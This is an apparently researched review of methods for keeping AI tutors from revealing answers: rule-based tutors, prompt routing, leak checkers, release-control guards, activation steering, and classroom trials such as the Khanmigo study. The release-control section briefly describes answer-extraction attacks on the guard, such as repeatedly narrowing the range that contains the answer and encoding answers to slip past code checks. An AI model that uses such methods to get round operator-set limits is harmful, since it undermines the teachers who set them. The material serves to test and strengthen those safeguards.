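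In 144 simulated lessons, PedRAG's replies broke a Socratic principle 11.1% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a tutor with only a Socratic prompt and 33.9% for a baseline tutor. GPT-4o both wrote and evaluated the replies, and the evaluation criteria came from the same texts as the rules. The results therefore show how consistently the tutor followed one theory, but are a weaker measure of how well it taught.

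Nkambou and colleagues attribute about 40% of the remaining violations to the system asking a frustrated student another Socratic question when the student needed direct support. A reply can also follow the theory and still be unhelpful. In one example, a student asks "Am I doing this right? I'm not sure," and PedRAG asks what makes them uncertain. The evaluation counts this as correct and treats "Yes, that's correct!" as a critical violation, though many teachers would say yes. A system that can follow rules strictly therefore also needs rules for when to give students direct answers or support.

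### Choosing one prompt per conversation

A program can also learn which instructions work best, instead of following hand-written rules. In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, called a router, to pick one of 20 tutoring prompts. For example, one prompt makes the tutor a supportive coach, and another has the tutor ask the student to teach it the topic.

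After each conversation, a language model decides whether each of 14 features was present. Some describe the tutor, such as whether it adapted its help, and others describe the student, such as whether their answers were mostly correct. The score starts as a weighted sum:

raw score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₄c₁₄

Each c is 1 if the feature was present and 0 if not. The weights come from how strongly each feature correlated with experts' ratings of 138 conversations. The largest weight, 0.436, is for a student correcting or reflecting on a mistake. Showing curiosity has a weight of −0.161, so a student who asks a deeper "why" question lowers the tutor's score. A final formula rescales the sum to match the spread of scores in real conversations.

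The router is trained on these scores but does not receive the features as input. It chooses a prompt based on the subject and topic before the conversation begins, and the prompt then stays the same. The router can therefore select a teaching style for French or physics, but it can't change that style when a student fails twice or demands the answer.

In simulation, the router averaged 0.694, compared with 0.647 and 0.64 for two fixed prompts. The simulated students' motivation mattered far more than the prompt, with motivated students averaging 0.733 and unmotivated ones 0.544.

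Chang and colleagues then ran a randomised trial on a Dutch tutoring platform in March and April 2026, with 656 conversations from 359 high-school students. The router scored 0.565 and the platform's existing prompt 0.569, effectively no difference. Students went on to practice exercises after 20.8% of conversations with the router and 19.6% with the existing prompt, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.76).

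Two other results favour the router, but they are weak evidence. When it sampled prompts at random according to its estimated probabilities, 28.1% of conversations led to practice, but it did this only about a fifth of the time, so the group was small. Among longer conversations, those with the router were about three turns shorter. There was no significant difference in length across all conversations, and a shorter conversation is not necessarily a better lesson.

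In simulation before the trial, the router favoured the prompt that had students teach the topic, but with real students the coaching prompt scored higher (0.622 against 0.558). Routing might still help if the program could choose again during the lesson, but this trial did not test that.

### Checking the reply before sending it

Choosing a good move does not guarantee that the model carries it out. Zhao and colleagues tried two ways to catch a leak in the model's first attempt before it reached the student.

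With reasoning, the tutor must plan in writing how to guide the student before it writes the reply, and the software shows the student only the reply. For the line 3x = 22, the plan might be to ask what undoes adding 5 and leave the subtraction to the student. The plan is then the most recent text in the context when the reply begins, which probably makes a leak less likely.

With a checker, the tutor writes its reply as usual and a second model looks for the answer in it. If the second model finds a leak, another model call rewrites the reply. The table shows how often each tutor leaked the answer to the persistent simulated student.

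| Tutor | No defence | Checker and rewriter | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% | 61% | 38% |

These effects are large for methods that need no training. They also suggest that a weak model gains less because it has to do the planning or rewriting itself. Reasoning reduced Qwen2.5-7B's leakage from 88% to 10% on multiple-choice questions, but only from 88% to 41% on programming tasks.

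The checker's results may slightly overstate how well it prevents leaks. Zhao and colleagues appear to use the same judge to trigger rewrites and to count leaks, so a leak the judge misses would be neither rewritten nor counted. The judge agreed well with two human annotators (average kappa 0.81), though on only 30 examples.

Zhao and colleagues did not assess the quality of the hints, but their results with the mild simulated student suggest that the defences did not stop the tutor from being useful to a student who was willing to work. This student solved the problem in 75% of conversations with the undefended Qwen2.5-32B, 76% with the checker and 73% with reasoning.

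### Release control

A checker that only looks for the final answer can't enforce a teacher's choice between a light hint and a detailed one. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, proposes checking each reply against a permitted level of help. There are five levels, illustrated here with the equation:

| Level | What the tutor may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
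| Elicit | Ask for the student's reasoning | "How did you get that line?" |
| Scaffold | Point to a subgoal without the decisive calculation | "Which part do you want to have alone on the left?" |
| Concept | State an idea without applying it to these numbers | "Do the same thing to both sides." |
| Procedure | Name the procedure but leave the student to carry it out | "Subtract the number that was added." |
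| Worked answer | Give the solution, with permission for this problem | "3x = 17 − 5 = 12, so x = 4." |

The model writes a reply, and code checks it for forbidden numbers, equations and operations. A second model can then read the reply together with the earlier conversation, since several harmless hints may add up to the answer. If either check fails, the student gets a fixed fallback message for that level:

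released reply = the model's reply if every active check passes, otherwise the fallback

The system records each decision, so a developer can tell whether a leak happened because the system chose the wrong level or because a check missed it. Only the teacher or the platform can permit a worked answer, and a student's claim to have permission has no effect.

Kadir tested the guard on 599 replies from a Gemini 3.5 tutor. Three model judges looked for leaks and scored helpfulness from 1 to 2.

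| Tutor | Replies replaced | Flagged by most judges | Flagged by any judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no guard | 0 | 181 | 392 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5, strict guard | 581 | 0 | 237 | 1.30 |
| Fixed scaffolding messages, no guard | 0 | 0 | 54 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5, no guard | 0 | 19 | 143 | 1.90 |

The strict guard removed every leak that most judges had flagged, but it replaced 97% of the replies, including at least 189 that no judge had flagged. Students would mostly have received standard messages, and a tutor that used only fixed scaffolding messages did better on both leaks and helpfulness. The Gemini 2.5 tutor, which had its own prompt and did not receive the solution, leaked little and stayed helpful without any guard. It may therefore be worth trying another model and prompt before adding a strict guard.

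In a later test, Kadir fixed the analysis in advance and used 480 attempts to extract answers to new problems. The guard reduced the number of conversations that most judges flagged from 42 to 8. Four of those eight came from an attack that repeatedly narrows the range containing the answer, much like GPT-5's hint that the answer lay between 9 and 11.

The guard roughly halved the leaks that human raters found. At least two of the three raters found a leak in 32 of 117 conversations without the guard and in 16 of 119 with it. The panel of model judges detected only about a tenth of these leaks, so the zero in the table does not mean there were no leaks. All three human raters also rated the guarded replies as less helpful, by 0.5 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale.

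Code checks are also easy to overfit to known examples. After Kadir revised the rules on 200 test cases, they classified all 200 correctly, but they caught none of the leaks in 200 new cases that tested encoded answers. A model verifier caught 83% of those leaks.

The guard can also make a tutor give the answer when the teacher has allowed it. In 20 tests with permission, the model gave the answer 14 times, and the guard replaced the other six replies with a message that contained it. Most leakage studies do not test whether a tutor gives the answer when allowed. But the tests of the guard mainly used the two lightest levels, so it is unclear how well it enforces the levels between a subgoal and a worked answer.

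### Delay and blocked replies

Each added step makes the student wait longer. StratL has to finish its assessment before the tutor can start writing. A checker needs the whole reply, so the software can't display the words as the model produces them. If assessment takes one second, writing three and checking one, the student waits five seconds, or eight if the reply needs a three-second rewrite. Without these steps, the student could start reading almost immediately.

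*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* describes a programming tutor that limits this delay by using a model judge only for replies on risky turns. A program checks every reply for solution code. A separate component uses the student's record, not their messages, to set the maximum amount of help, so students cannot raise the limit by arguing with the tutor.

The same system revises a reply rather than refusing it when possible, and blocking an acceptable reply counts as a failure. Developers of any checker should report both the share of leaks it catches and the share of acceptable replies it blocks. They also need to read the replacement replies, because a reply that leaks nothing may still not help the student.

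## Changing the model's internal activations

A program can add "give a hint" to the prompt before every reply, but the model may still explain the whole step. Activation steering instead changes the model's activations, the intermediate results it computes between the context and the next token. While the model computes a reply, software adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations, leaving the weights and the prompt unchanged. Fawzi and colleagues used this method to build PIVOT, which has vectors for each of the seven tutor moves.

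### The residual stream

A language model processes text in a few dozen layers. For each token it holds a list of several thousand numbers, which at first represents little more than the token itself. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of one layer in two steps, where h is the list for the current token:

h̃ = h + attention(the lists for this token and all earlier ones)

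next h = h̃ + feed-forward(h̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it, so the list is a running total, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token.

A direction in the residual stream is a fixed pattern of changes to these numbers, such as raising one and lowering another. Some behaviours, including refusing a request or writing politely, correspond roughly to directions. Steering moves the list along a direction v:

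h′ = h + α × v

The strength α sets how far adding the vector v shifts the model's activations. Most methods add the scaled vector for every token of the reply, at one layer or several. The simplest way to find v is to record activations when the model shows a behaviour and when it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other.

### An example with two numbers

Suppose the list had only two numbers. Before the tutor asks a question, they average (1, 3), and before it explains, they average (3, 1). The vector for asking is then

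v = (1, 3) − (3, 1) = (−2, 2)

A student writes 3x = 22 and adds "just tell me", which sets the activations to (3, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, assume the reply can start only with "Subtract" or "How", and that the two activations are the scores for those words, in that order. The model turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of both.

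| Strength α | Activations | Chance that the reply starts with "How" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 12% |
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | 50% |
| 1 | (1, 3) | 88% |
| 1.5 | (0, 4) | 98% |
| 4 | (−5, 9) | Almost 100% |

In a real model, the same numbers also carry information about the equation, the student's mistake and the grammar of the sentence. At a strength of 4, the activations are far from anything the later layers processed in training, so the reply may be garbled or off topic.

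How well a vector works also depends on where the developer reads the activations. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards particular topics, writing styles and refusals, changing only the source of the vector. Vectors read at the end of an instruction, just before the reply, succeeded in 48% of tests on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished replies that showed the behaviour. Averaging activations over a collection of good hints may therefore be a poor way to get a hint vector.

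### How PIVOT learns a tutor move

Tutor moves pose another problem, because a hint has no single opposite. A reply that isn't a hint could be feedback, a focusing question or a full explanation. Fawzi and colleagues solve this by letting the model produce its own near misses. They use Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion weights, and learn vectors for twelve of its layers. For each move, they repeat four steps over five rounds:

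1. Generate. The model continues tutoring conversations from MathDial and ConvoLearn with the current vectors switched on. Some prompts leave the choice of move open, some ask for the target move, and some ask for moves that have been rare so far.
2. Judge. A larger Qwen model labels the move in each reply and checks whether the reply is relevant and fluent. A reply that makes the target move has to pass both checks.
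3. Pair. The software matches a reply that makes the target move with one that makes a different move. For hints, a pair might be "What would undo adding 5?" and "So 17 − 5 is…?", which is a prompt.
4. Update. Training adjusts the vectors to make the first reply more likely and the second less likely. The model's weights stay frozen.

The loss is the one from direct preference optimisation, except that training changes only the vectors:

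Δ = log(P_v(target) / P₀(target)) − log(P_v(other) / P₀(other))

loss = −w × log σ(0.1 × Δ) + 0.008 × (average squared length of the twelve vectors)

P_v is a reply's probability with steering, and P₀ is its probability without steering. The weight w is larger for moves that the model often makes instead of the target, so training focuses the vectors on the hardest distinctions. w is smaller if the target reply is malformed or too long. The last term keeps the vectors short, because long vectors damage the generated text.

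Training all seven moves took about five hours on two machines with four high-end graphics processors each. Generating new pairs in every round seems to help. When Fawzi and colleagues trained an older method, which learns from a fixed set, on all the finished pairs for the same number of steps, its hit rates were lower for every move.

### Hit rates and relevance

The main test used 20 conversations from each of three collections. StudyChat, which contains real students' messages from a university AI course, was not used in training. The table gives averages over the seven moves at strength 1.5.

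| Conversations | Made the requested move | Relevant | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial (school maths) | 88.9% | 75.0% | 87.9% |
| ConvoLearn (earth science) | 88.2% | 96.2% | 93.8% |
| StudyChat (university AI course) | 80.6% | 75.2% | 86.8% |

These hit rates are high compared with what the model could reach without steering. Unsteered, the model picked its own move and each reply got one label, so its hit rates for the seven moves could add up to at most 100%, an average of about 14%. The StudyChat result also suggests that the vectors work beyond the subjects in the training data.

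*Latent-IM* (2026) provides independent evidence that steering can select dialogue moves. In a model that processes speech, vectors for moves such as asking and explaining raised the share of replies with the intended move from 33% to 65%. The share rose from 5% to 96% for questions and from 7% to 70% for explanations, so some moves were easier to produce than others.

PIVOT's relevance scores are weaker. A quarter of the steered replies on MathDial and StudyChat failed a check that tests only whether the reply belongs in the conversation. The teacher needs replies that are relevant and make the right move, but Fawzi and colleagues do not report how often replies did both. The MathDial figures imply that between 64% and 75% of the steered replies did.

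Hit rates were usually best between strengths 1 and 2, and relevance and fluency fell sharply above 2. The best strength also differed between moves. When Fawzi and colleagues applied the same vectors to a version of the model without chat training, hints worked best at strength 1 and metacognition at 2.5. Hints reached a hit rate of only 64%, while the other six moves reached between 86% and 99%. They attribute the lower rate for hints to the difficulty of helping without giving the answer away.

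The number and position of the layers also matter. A vector at a single layer did worse than the twelve vectors together for every move, even when its length matched their total. Removing the vectors from the last four layers did no harm, but removing those from the first four lowered the hit rate for six of the seven moves.

A stronger hint vector makes the model more likely to give a hint, but nothing in the training makes the hint reveal more. A teacher who wants the model to give more help has to switch moves, for example from a pump to a hint or from a hint to an assertion.

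### Adding and subtracting moves

Vectors can be combined by adding them at each layer, each with its own strength:

v = α₁ × v₁ + α₂ × v₂ + …

A negative strength subtracts a move. Fawzi and colleagues tried this on feedback, where the tutor should judge the answer and stop. At strength 1, only 48% of replies did so. Others went on to explain, as in "That is correct. The viscosity depends on the temperature and gas content." The combination

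v = v(feedback) − 0.3 × [v(hint) + v(assertion) + v(focusing) + v(pump)]

raised the hit rate to 73%. The idea is to remove what feedback shares with its neighbours. If the feedback vector were (2, 2) and the assertion vector (4, 0), subtracting 0.3 of the second from the first would leave (0.8, 2), with much less of the push towards explaining.

But raising the strength of the feedback vector to 1.5 gave 72%, so subtraction had no clear advantage. Subtraction might damage the text less, but the paper gives no relevance or fluency scores for it.

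It is harder to tell whether adding moves works, because the judge gives each reply a single label, which can't confirm that the reply contains both moves. In at least three of the paper's ten examples, including one that combined feedback with a pump, the judge labelled the blended reply a hint when neither move was a hint.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone or rhyme, on two small open models. As they combined more vectors, up to four, the text showed each preference less and became less coherent, whichever way they combined them. Many vectors also had less effect on emails and summaries than on the short questions used to build the vectors. Vectors for tutor moves may combine better, but this needs testing because teachers use several moves at once.

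### What thirty teachers preferred

Fawzi and colleagues gave 30 teachers with experience of primary or elementary maths sliders for six of the moves, leaving out the prompt move. At 100%, a slider applied a strength of 1.5. Each teacher used the sliders to steer a conversation of up to five turns between the tutor and a simulated student, who might be stuck, partly right or passive. Teachers could adjust the sliders and regenerate the conversation until they were satisfied. They then compared the result with a neutral conversation from the same prompt with every slider at zero.

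Twenty-two teachers preferred the steered conversation, three preferred the neutral one and five had no preference. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 4.23 for support that did not reveal too much and 3.77 for how clear the sliders' effect was.

The comparison favours steering even if the vectors have no effect, because teachers could regenerate the steered conversation and keep the best version. If the sliders did nothing and each teacher kept the best of three conversations, a fourth would be better only a quarter of the time, so 75% of teachers would prefer their own. In the study, 73% did. The teachers also knew which conversation they had controlled, and had read in the instructions that ordinary AI tutors are hard to control. A fairer study would let teachers regenerate the neutral conversation as often, or edit its prompt, and would hide which conversation was steered.

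How teachers used the sliders is more informative. They chose hints in all three situations, focusing questions especially for stuck students, and assertions relatively more for passive ones. The most common combination for stuck students was focusing, hint and pump. This suggests teachers want to choose different moves for different students, whether or not steering is the best way to produce those moves.

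Each setting applied to a whole conversation, so the study did not test whether a teacher could change the move halfway through. Software could easily swap the vectors between two replies, but the tutor might keep using the old move because of its earlier replies, as can happen after a change of prompt.

### The missing comparison with a prompt

PIVOT's neutral tutor has a prompt that defines the moves and tells the model to choose one. The natural alternative to steering is a prompt that names the move the teacher wants, but Fawzi and colleagues do not report how often the model follows such a prompt without steering. The vectors add little if "give a hint" already produces a hint 90% of the time, but a lot if it does so only half the time.

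A developer could settle this by running the selection test on four versions of the tutor: one with an open prompt, one with a prompt that names the move, one with the vector alone, and one with both the naming prompt and the vector.

The model that scores the results should be different from the one that chooses the training pairs. PIVOT uses the same Qwen model for both, so training may partly have tuned the vectors to produce whatever that model labels as a hint. The model's labels closely matched people's when tested, but training against them may produce more replies that the model mislabels. People should therefore label some of the steered replies as well.

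No test of PIVOT includes a student who keeps demanding the answer. Steering has one advantage here, because the student's messages can't change the vector or stop the software from adding it, but they do change the activations the software adds it to. In the two-number example, an insistent student might move the starting point from (3, 1) to (5, 1). Steering at strength 1 would then give a 50% chance of a question, down from 88%. How much real students can weaken the effect is unknown.

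Steering also requires access to the model's activations, whereas prompting doesn't. A school or company running an open model has this access, but one using a commercial model through the provider's standard interface normally doesn't.

### How steering compares with prompting elsewhere

Direct comparisons exist for other tasks. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, asked two small Google models to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to unrelated requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (C), followed the request (I) and read fluently (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

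score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A zero on any part makes the whole score zero, so a method can't score well by inserting the concept into nonsensical text. Prompting beat every steering method tested, and stronger steering always made the model worse at following the request.

Two methods from May 2026 do better. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, noticed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. They trained a method to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a strength that depends on the current activations:

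h′ = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × v

Training sets w, b and v. When the middle term is zero, the token's activations do not change. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with a small neural network that takes a description of the concept as input and changes the activations in three steps.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
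| Difference between averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Best steering method in *AxBench* | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Jin and colleagues | 1.025 | 1.185 |

The table covers concepts that the methods had trained on, and the methods that use only one layer all take activations from the same one. For concepts that its network had not been trained on, the method of Jin and colleagues scored 1.015 on the smaller model and 1.113 on the larger one, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. A teacher might therefore be able to describe a new kind of hint, such as one that names an operation but does no arithmetic, without having to wait for someone to train a vector for it.

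Steering can therefore beat prompting on this benchmark, but its lead was much smaller on the larger model (0.02 rather than 0.25 for new concepts). Two model sizes don't establish a trend, but both models date from 2024, and current commercial tutors run on models that follow prompts much better.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many candidate features without labelled examples, did especially badly in *AxBench*. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that choosing and labelling the features more carefully brings their performance close to that of a common form of fine-tuning, which had itself scored below prompting.

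Heyman and Vandeputte had more mixed results with format instructions, such as writing a certain number of sections. The larger Gemma model followed 72% of the instructions with their best steering method, 86% with a prompt, and 93% with both. On the three other models, the best combination beat the prompt by 17 to 24 percentage points, although the text usually became less coherent. A developer with access to the activations should probably try adding steering to the prompt before trying to replace the prompt with steering.

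### When steering might be worth the trouble

Steering may help most when an instruction conflicts with a model's usual behaviour. Zhu and Zhu found that prompting worked well for getting models to put a final maths answer in a box, which they tend to do anyway, but steering was better at getting them to write it as plain text. Withholding an answer also conflicts with a model's usual behaviour, so steering might work better than prompting for tutoring too, though nobody has tested this directly.

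Their main experiment suggests a way to reduce the damage to relevance. They steered only the last token before the reply, or that token and the next four. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control while preserving more of the model's accuracy on other questions. PIVOT steers every token, but the first words of a tutor's reply, such as "How did you get", largely determine its tutoring move, so stopping early would be a simple change to try.

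The evidence about longer conversations is less encouraging. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, built vectors for six occupations, including a general professor and a professor of corporate law. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector alone at best matched a prompt in expressing the role. On Llama-3.1-8B, a vector alone expressed the role about 20 percentage points less often than a prompt. Adding a weak vector to the prompt raised the share of answers fully in role by 5 to 8 percentage points where the text stayed coherent.

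Over 30 turns, however, adding the vector did not slow the role's decline. This is surprising because software adds the vector to every token, so the model can't attend to it less over time, as it may with a system prompt. The earlier replies in the context may contribute to the decline. The effect of a tutor-move vector might fade in the same way, and the five-turn conversations in the teacher study were too short to show this.

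Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also found that the Llama vectors barely changed the model's replies, even though, like the Qwen vectors, they came out almost the same each time and were easy to tell apart. A developer therefore has to test what the tutor writes, on the model that students will use.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that the same vector has very different effects on different inputs. For a significant share of inputs, the behaviour changed in the opposite direction, according to a summary in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The 2024 study used simpler vectors on older models, and PIVOT's training may avoid some of the problem. Reporting hit rates separately for students who are stuck, nearly right or asking for the answer would still be useful, because the hint vector could usually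 fail for one of these groups even with an average hit rate of 89%.

### Vectors for a tutor's style

Steering can also target an individual tutor's teaching style. Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, used online maths conversations between real students and 21 expert tutors. On the same inequalities problem, one tutor used emojis and led the student through each step, while another was brief and asked the student to test a solution.

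The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all the tutors' messages, which gave them a generic tutor. For each point in a conversation, they then paired what the real tutor had written with what the generic one would write, and trained a vector to prefer the real message. All 21 tutors share the vector v, and each has a personal coefficient δ:

h′ = h + α × δ × v

A model judge found the steered message closer to the real tutor's style than the generic one in 58.7% of comparisons from the middle of conversations, where most of the teaching happens. Over whole conversations, this share rose from about 54% to 58% as steering strength increased, but the wording began to match the real tutor's less well. Steering made opening messages less like the real ones in meaning, probably because greetings vary little between tutors.

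The effect is modest and may not reflect much about individual tutors. The coefficients average 1 and typically differ from that by only about 10%, so the model's activations shift in the same direction by nearly the same amount for every tutor. Much of the improvement could come from how real tutors in general differ from a fine-tuned model. However, Lee and colleagues find that the coefficients correspond to consistent differences in behaviour. A direct test would apply one tutor's coefficient to another's conversations and check whether the judge's assessments change.

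A single direction also limits what a teacher can choose. Changing the amount of v may make the tutor more or less like a typical human, but it can't control warmth and the amount of help separately. PIVOT's separate vectors are better for this, and a teacher can understand a slider labelled "hint" without knowing anything about the people in the training data.

### Is Socratic teaching missing or unused?

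Steering can only bring out behaviour that a model can already produce. If language models had never learned to ask useful questions, developers would have to train them to, but if they can ask such questions and give answers by default, a prompt or a steering vector could be enough.

One teacher, frustrated that a prompted tutor kept giving in to students, studied the internal activations of Gemma-2-2B. The teacher compared activations for Socratic and direct replies in MathDial and took the average difference as a "teacher axis". A second method, based on replies the model wrote under contrasting prompts, gave almost exactly the same direction at every layer. The teacher concluded that the model had the ability to tutor Socratically, and that training it as an assistant had moved it in an unrelated direction without suppressing that ability.

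The evidence for the second part is weak. It rests on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The teacher axis and the change caused by assistant training had a similarity of 0.03. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.03 is unremarkable and does not show what the training did to Socratic teaching. The nearly perfect match between the two methods also needs explaining, because they used different texts and read the activations at different points. Both may have picked up something other than teaching.

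Steering along the axis had no effect either. On 200 problems, 6% of replies were Socratic with or without the vector, compared with 7.5% with a random vector. The test used a version of the model without assistant training, so the result might differ for a chat model.

Another experiment tracked the chat model's activations through conversations in which students wrote things like "I'm confused" or "can you just explain". In the later layers, the activations moved away from the Socratic end of the axis. This could mean the model was becoming more likely to reveal the answer, but the conversations were also getting longer, and a confused student may need an explanation. Since shifting the activations along the axis did not change the replies, the axis can't yet be used to predict when a tutor is about to reveal the answer.

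PIVOT provides better evidence that the model already has the ability, because it changes what the tutor writes while the weights stay frozen. Its vectors also work on the version of Qwen3.5-9B without chat training, so the tutoring moves don't depend on that training. The large improvement from a detailed prompt in the TutorMoments test is further evidence. Current models can evidently write a hint or a focusing question, but they often don't without some intervention.

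A vector does not give the model the ability to judge when to offer a hint. The hint vector makes a hint more likely even when the student has failed three times and needs to see the step. In PIVOT, the teacher decides when a hint is appropriate. Fawzi and colleagues suggest a scheduler that would change the vectors as the student progresses. Like StratL, the scheduler would have to judge the student's state correctly after every message.

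## Testing whether students learn more

Even a tutor that makes the right move after every message may not help students learn. The largest trial so far of a tutor built to guide students took place in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students practised maths on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks questions. These students did slightly better than students in the usual remedial sessions, but the gain was about what Khan Academy practice produces without an AI tutor, and most students rarely used Khanmigo.

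A trial like this has to test students after they stop using the tutor, because the tutor could have done the work on any problem they solved with its help. Macina and colleagues hid the tutor's words from their simulated student for the same reason. Delaying the test also helps, because a student may follow a method a minute after hearing it but forget it within a week.

### The Khanmigo trial

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on an experiment in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Students who are behind in maths attend an extra session of 25 to 40 minutes each day, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued with teacher-led practice and, in 14 of the 18 schools, other maths software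 without an AI tutor.

The outcome was the score on a standard maths test that the district gives all its students three times a year. The main analysis covers 6,902 cases in which a student took the test at both the start and the end of a term. The table gives the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

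| Who and when | Gain over the usual sessions |
|---|---|
| All assigned students, per term | 0.040 |
| All assigned students, first year | 0.020 |
| All assigned students, second year | 0.084 |
| All assigned students, per year over both years | 0.062 |
| Estimate for taking part throughout the second year | 0.142 |

The evidence for a gain is fairly weak. The first-year result could easily be due to chance, and the gain per term is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051 on the more cautious statistical test). The district also used the test that measured these gains to choose each student's Khan Academy exercises, so the exercises may have prepared students unusually well for it. Results from the state's own test, which was not used to choose exercises, are not yet available.

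Students who catch up leave the remedial sessions but stay in the analysis, so most of these figures include many who no longer used the program. The last row adjusts for this and gives 0.14. Khan, the organisation's founder and chief executive, treats this as the main result in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a reasonable estimate for students who take part all year, but it comes from the better of the two years and measures the combined effect of the practice and the tutor.

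### Did Khanmigo add anything?

No group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the researchers compared their result with an earlier study of the same website. That study estimated an average gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the time most efficiently. The gain in the trial was 0.0072 per hour.

Given the margin of error, the trial's figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.015, which is three times the earlier average. This comparison therefore cannot show whether Khanmigo added a good deal or nothing, and it is safer to say only that nobody has measured a benefit. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, an article for the education news site The Hechinger Report, goes further and concludes that the tutor added nothing.

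Oreopoulos and Low also found that students who chatted more with Khanmigo scored slightly higher, but the link disappeared once the analysis accounted for how many skills the students had mastered. This is weaker evidence against the tutor than it seems, because if Khanmigo raised scores by helping students master skills, accounting for mastery would hide that benefit.

The records of how students used the tutor are more convincing. Students wrote to Khanmigo too rarely for even a very good tutor to have done much. For the second year, the researchers matched messages to exercises for 563 students. Almost all (96%) had written to it at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

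Many of the messages also contained little to work with:

| What the student sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

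The short answers are hard to interpret. A student who replies "12" when asked for 17 − 5 may be making little effort or doing what the tutor asked.

### Why students avoided it

Khanmigo was free to the students, available in compulsory sessions and one click away. Oreopoulos and Low therefore think the obstacle was behaviour rather than access. Asking for help takes effort immediately, while any benefit comes later, and struggling students are the least likely to ask. The researchers attribute the lack of conversation mainly to a lack of interest in learning, and less to a fault in the tutor.

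Barshay's more specific explanation is that students wanted answers and largely stopped using Khanmigo when it refused to give them. Some messages fit this, including one from a student who said there was no point redoing a problem they had already got wrong. Hou and colleagues also describe pupils who refused to use a tutor that only asked questions. But the Tennessee trial had no version of Khanmigo that explained things directly, so it cannot show whether students would have used such a version more or learned more from it.

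In January 2026 Khan Academy tried to make Khanmigo easier to reach by having it open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote to it. According to Barshay, Khanmigo has since been redesigned to offer little help before a student has tried a problem, and to work through the problem with the student after a wrong answer. Khan also plans to let a problem redone with the tutor's help count towards completing the exercise. The trial ended before this redesign reached schools.

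Khanmigo is not the only AI tutor with this problem. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Nearly half of the children assigned to use the tutor on their own never used it, even though they had time set aside for it. Other children had an adult with them to keep them engaged but not to teach them. These children used the tutor more, but according to Oreopoulos and Low, their reading did not improve.

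### When the software decides that help is needed

Unlike the Khanmigo trial, a companion experiment in the same Tennessee district compared students who had an AI tutor with students who used the same practice software without one (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*). It included more than 6,000 middle-school students, and half of each group had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The topic was fractions, according to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*.

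The tutor made students more likely to get the next question right, but its benefit on a short test a week later was small and uncertain. The rule about three correct answers did not improve later scores by itself. Combining the two gave the most encouraging result, but it was only marginally significant and mostly limited to the material in the first exercise. One lesson is too little evidence to be sure, but the results suggest that a tutor helps more when students have a reason to use what it tells them.

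A teacher can also provide the structure. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor, which an Arizona school district introduced to 6,000 middle-school students. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. About half the students solved at least two problems a week. These students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all.

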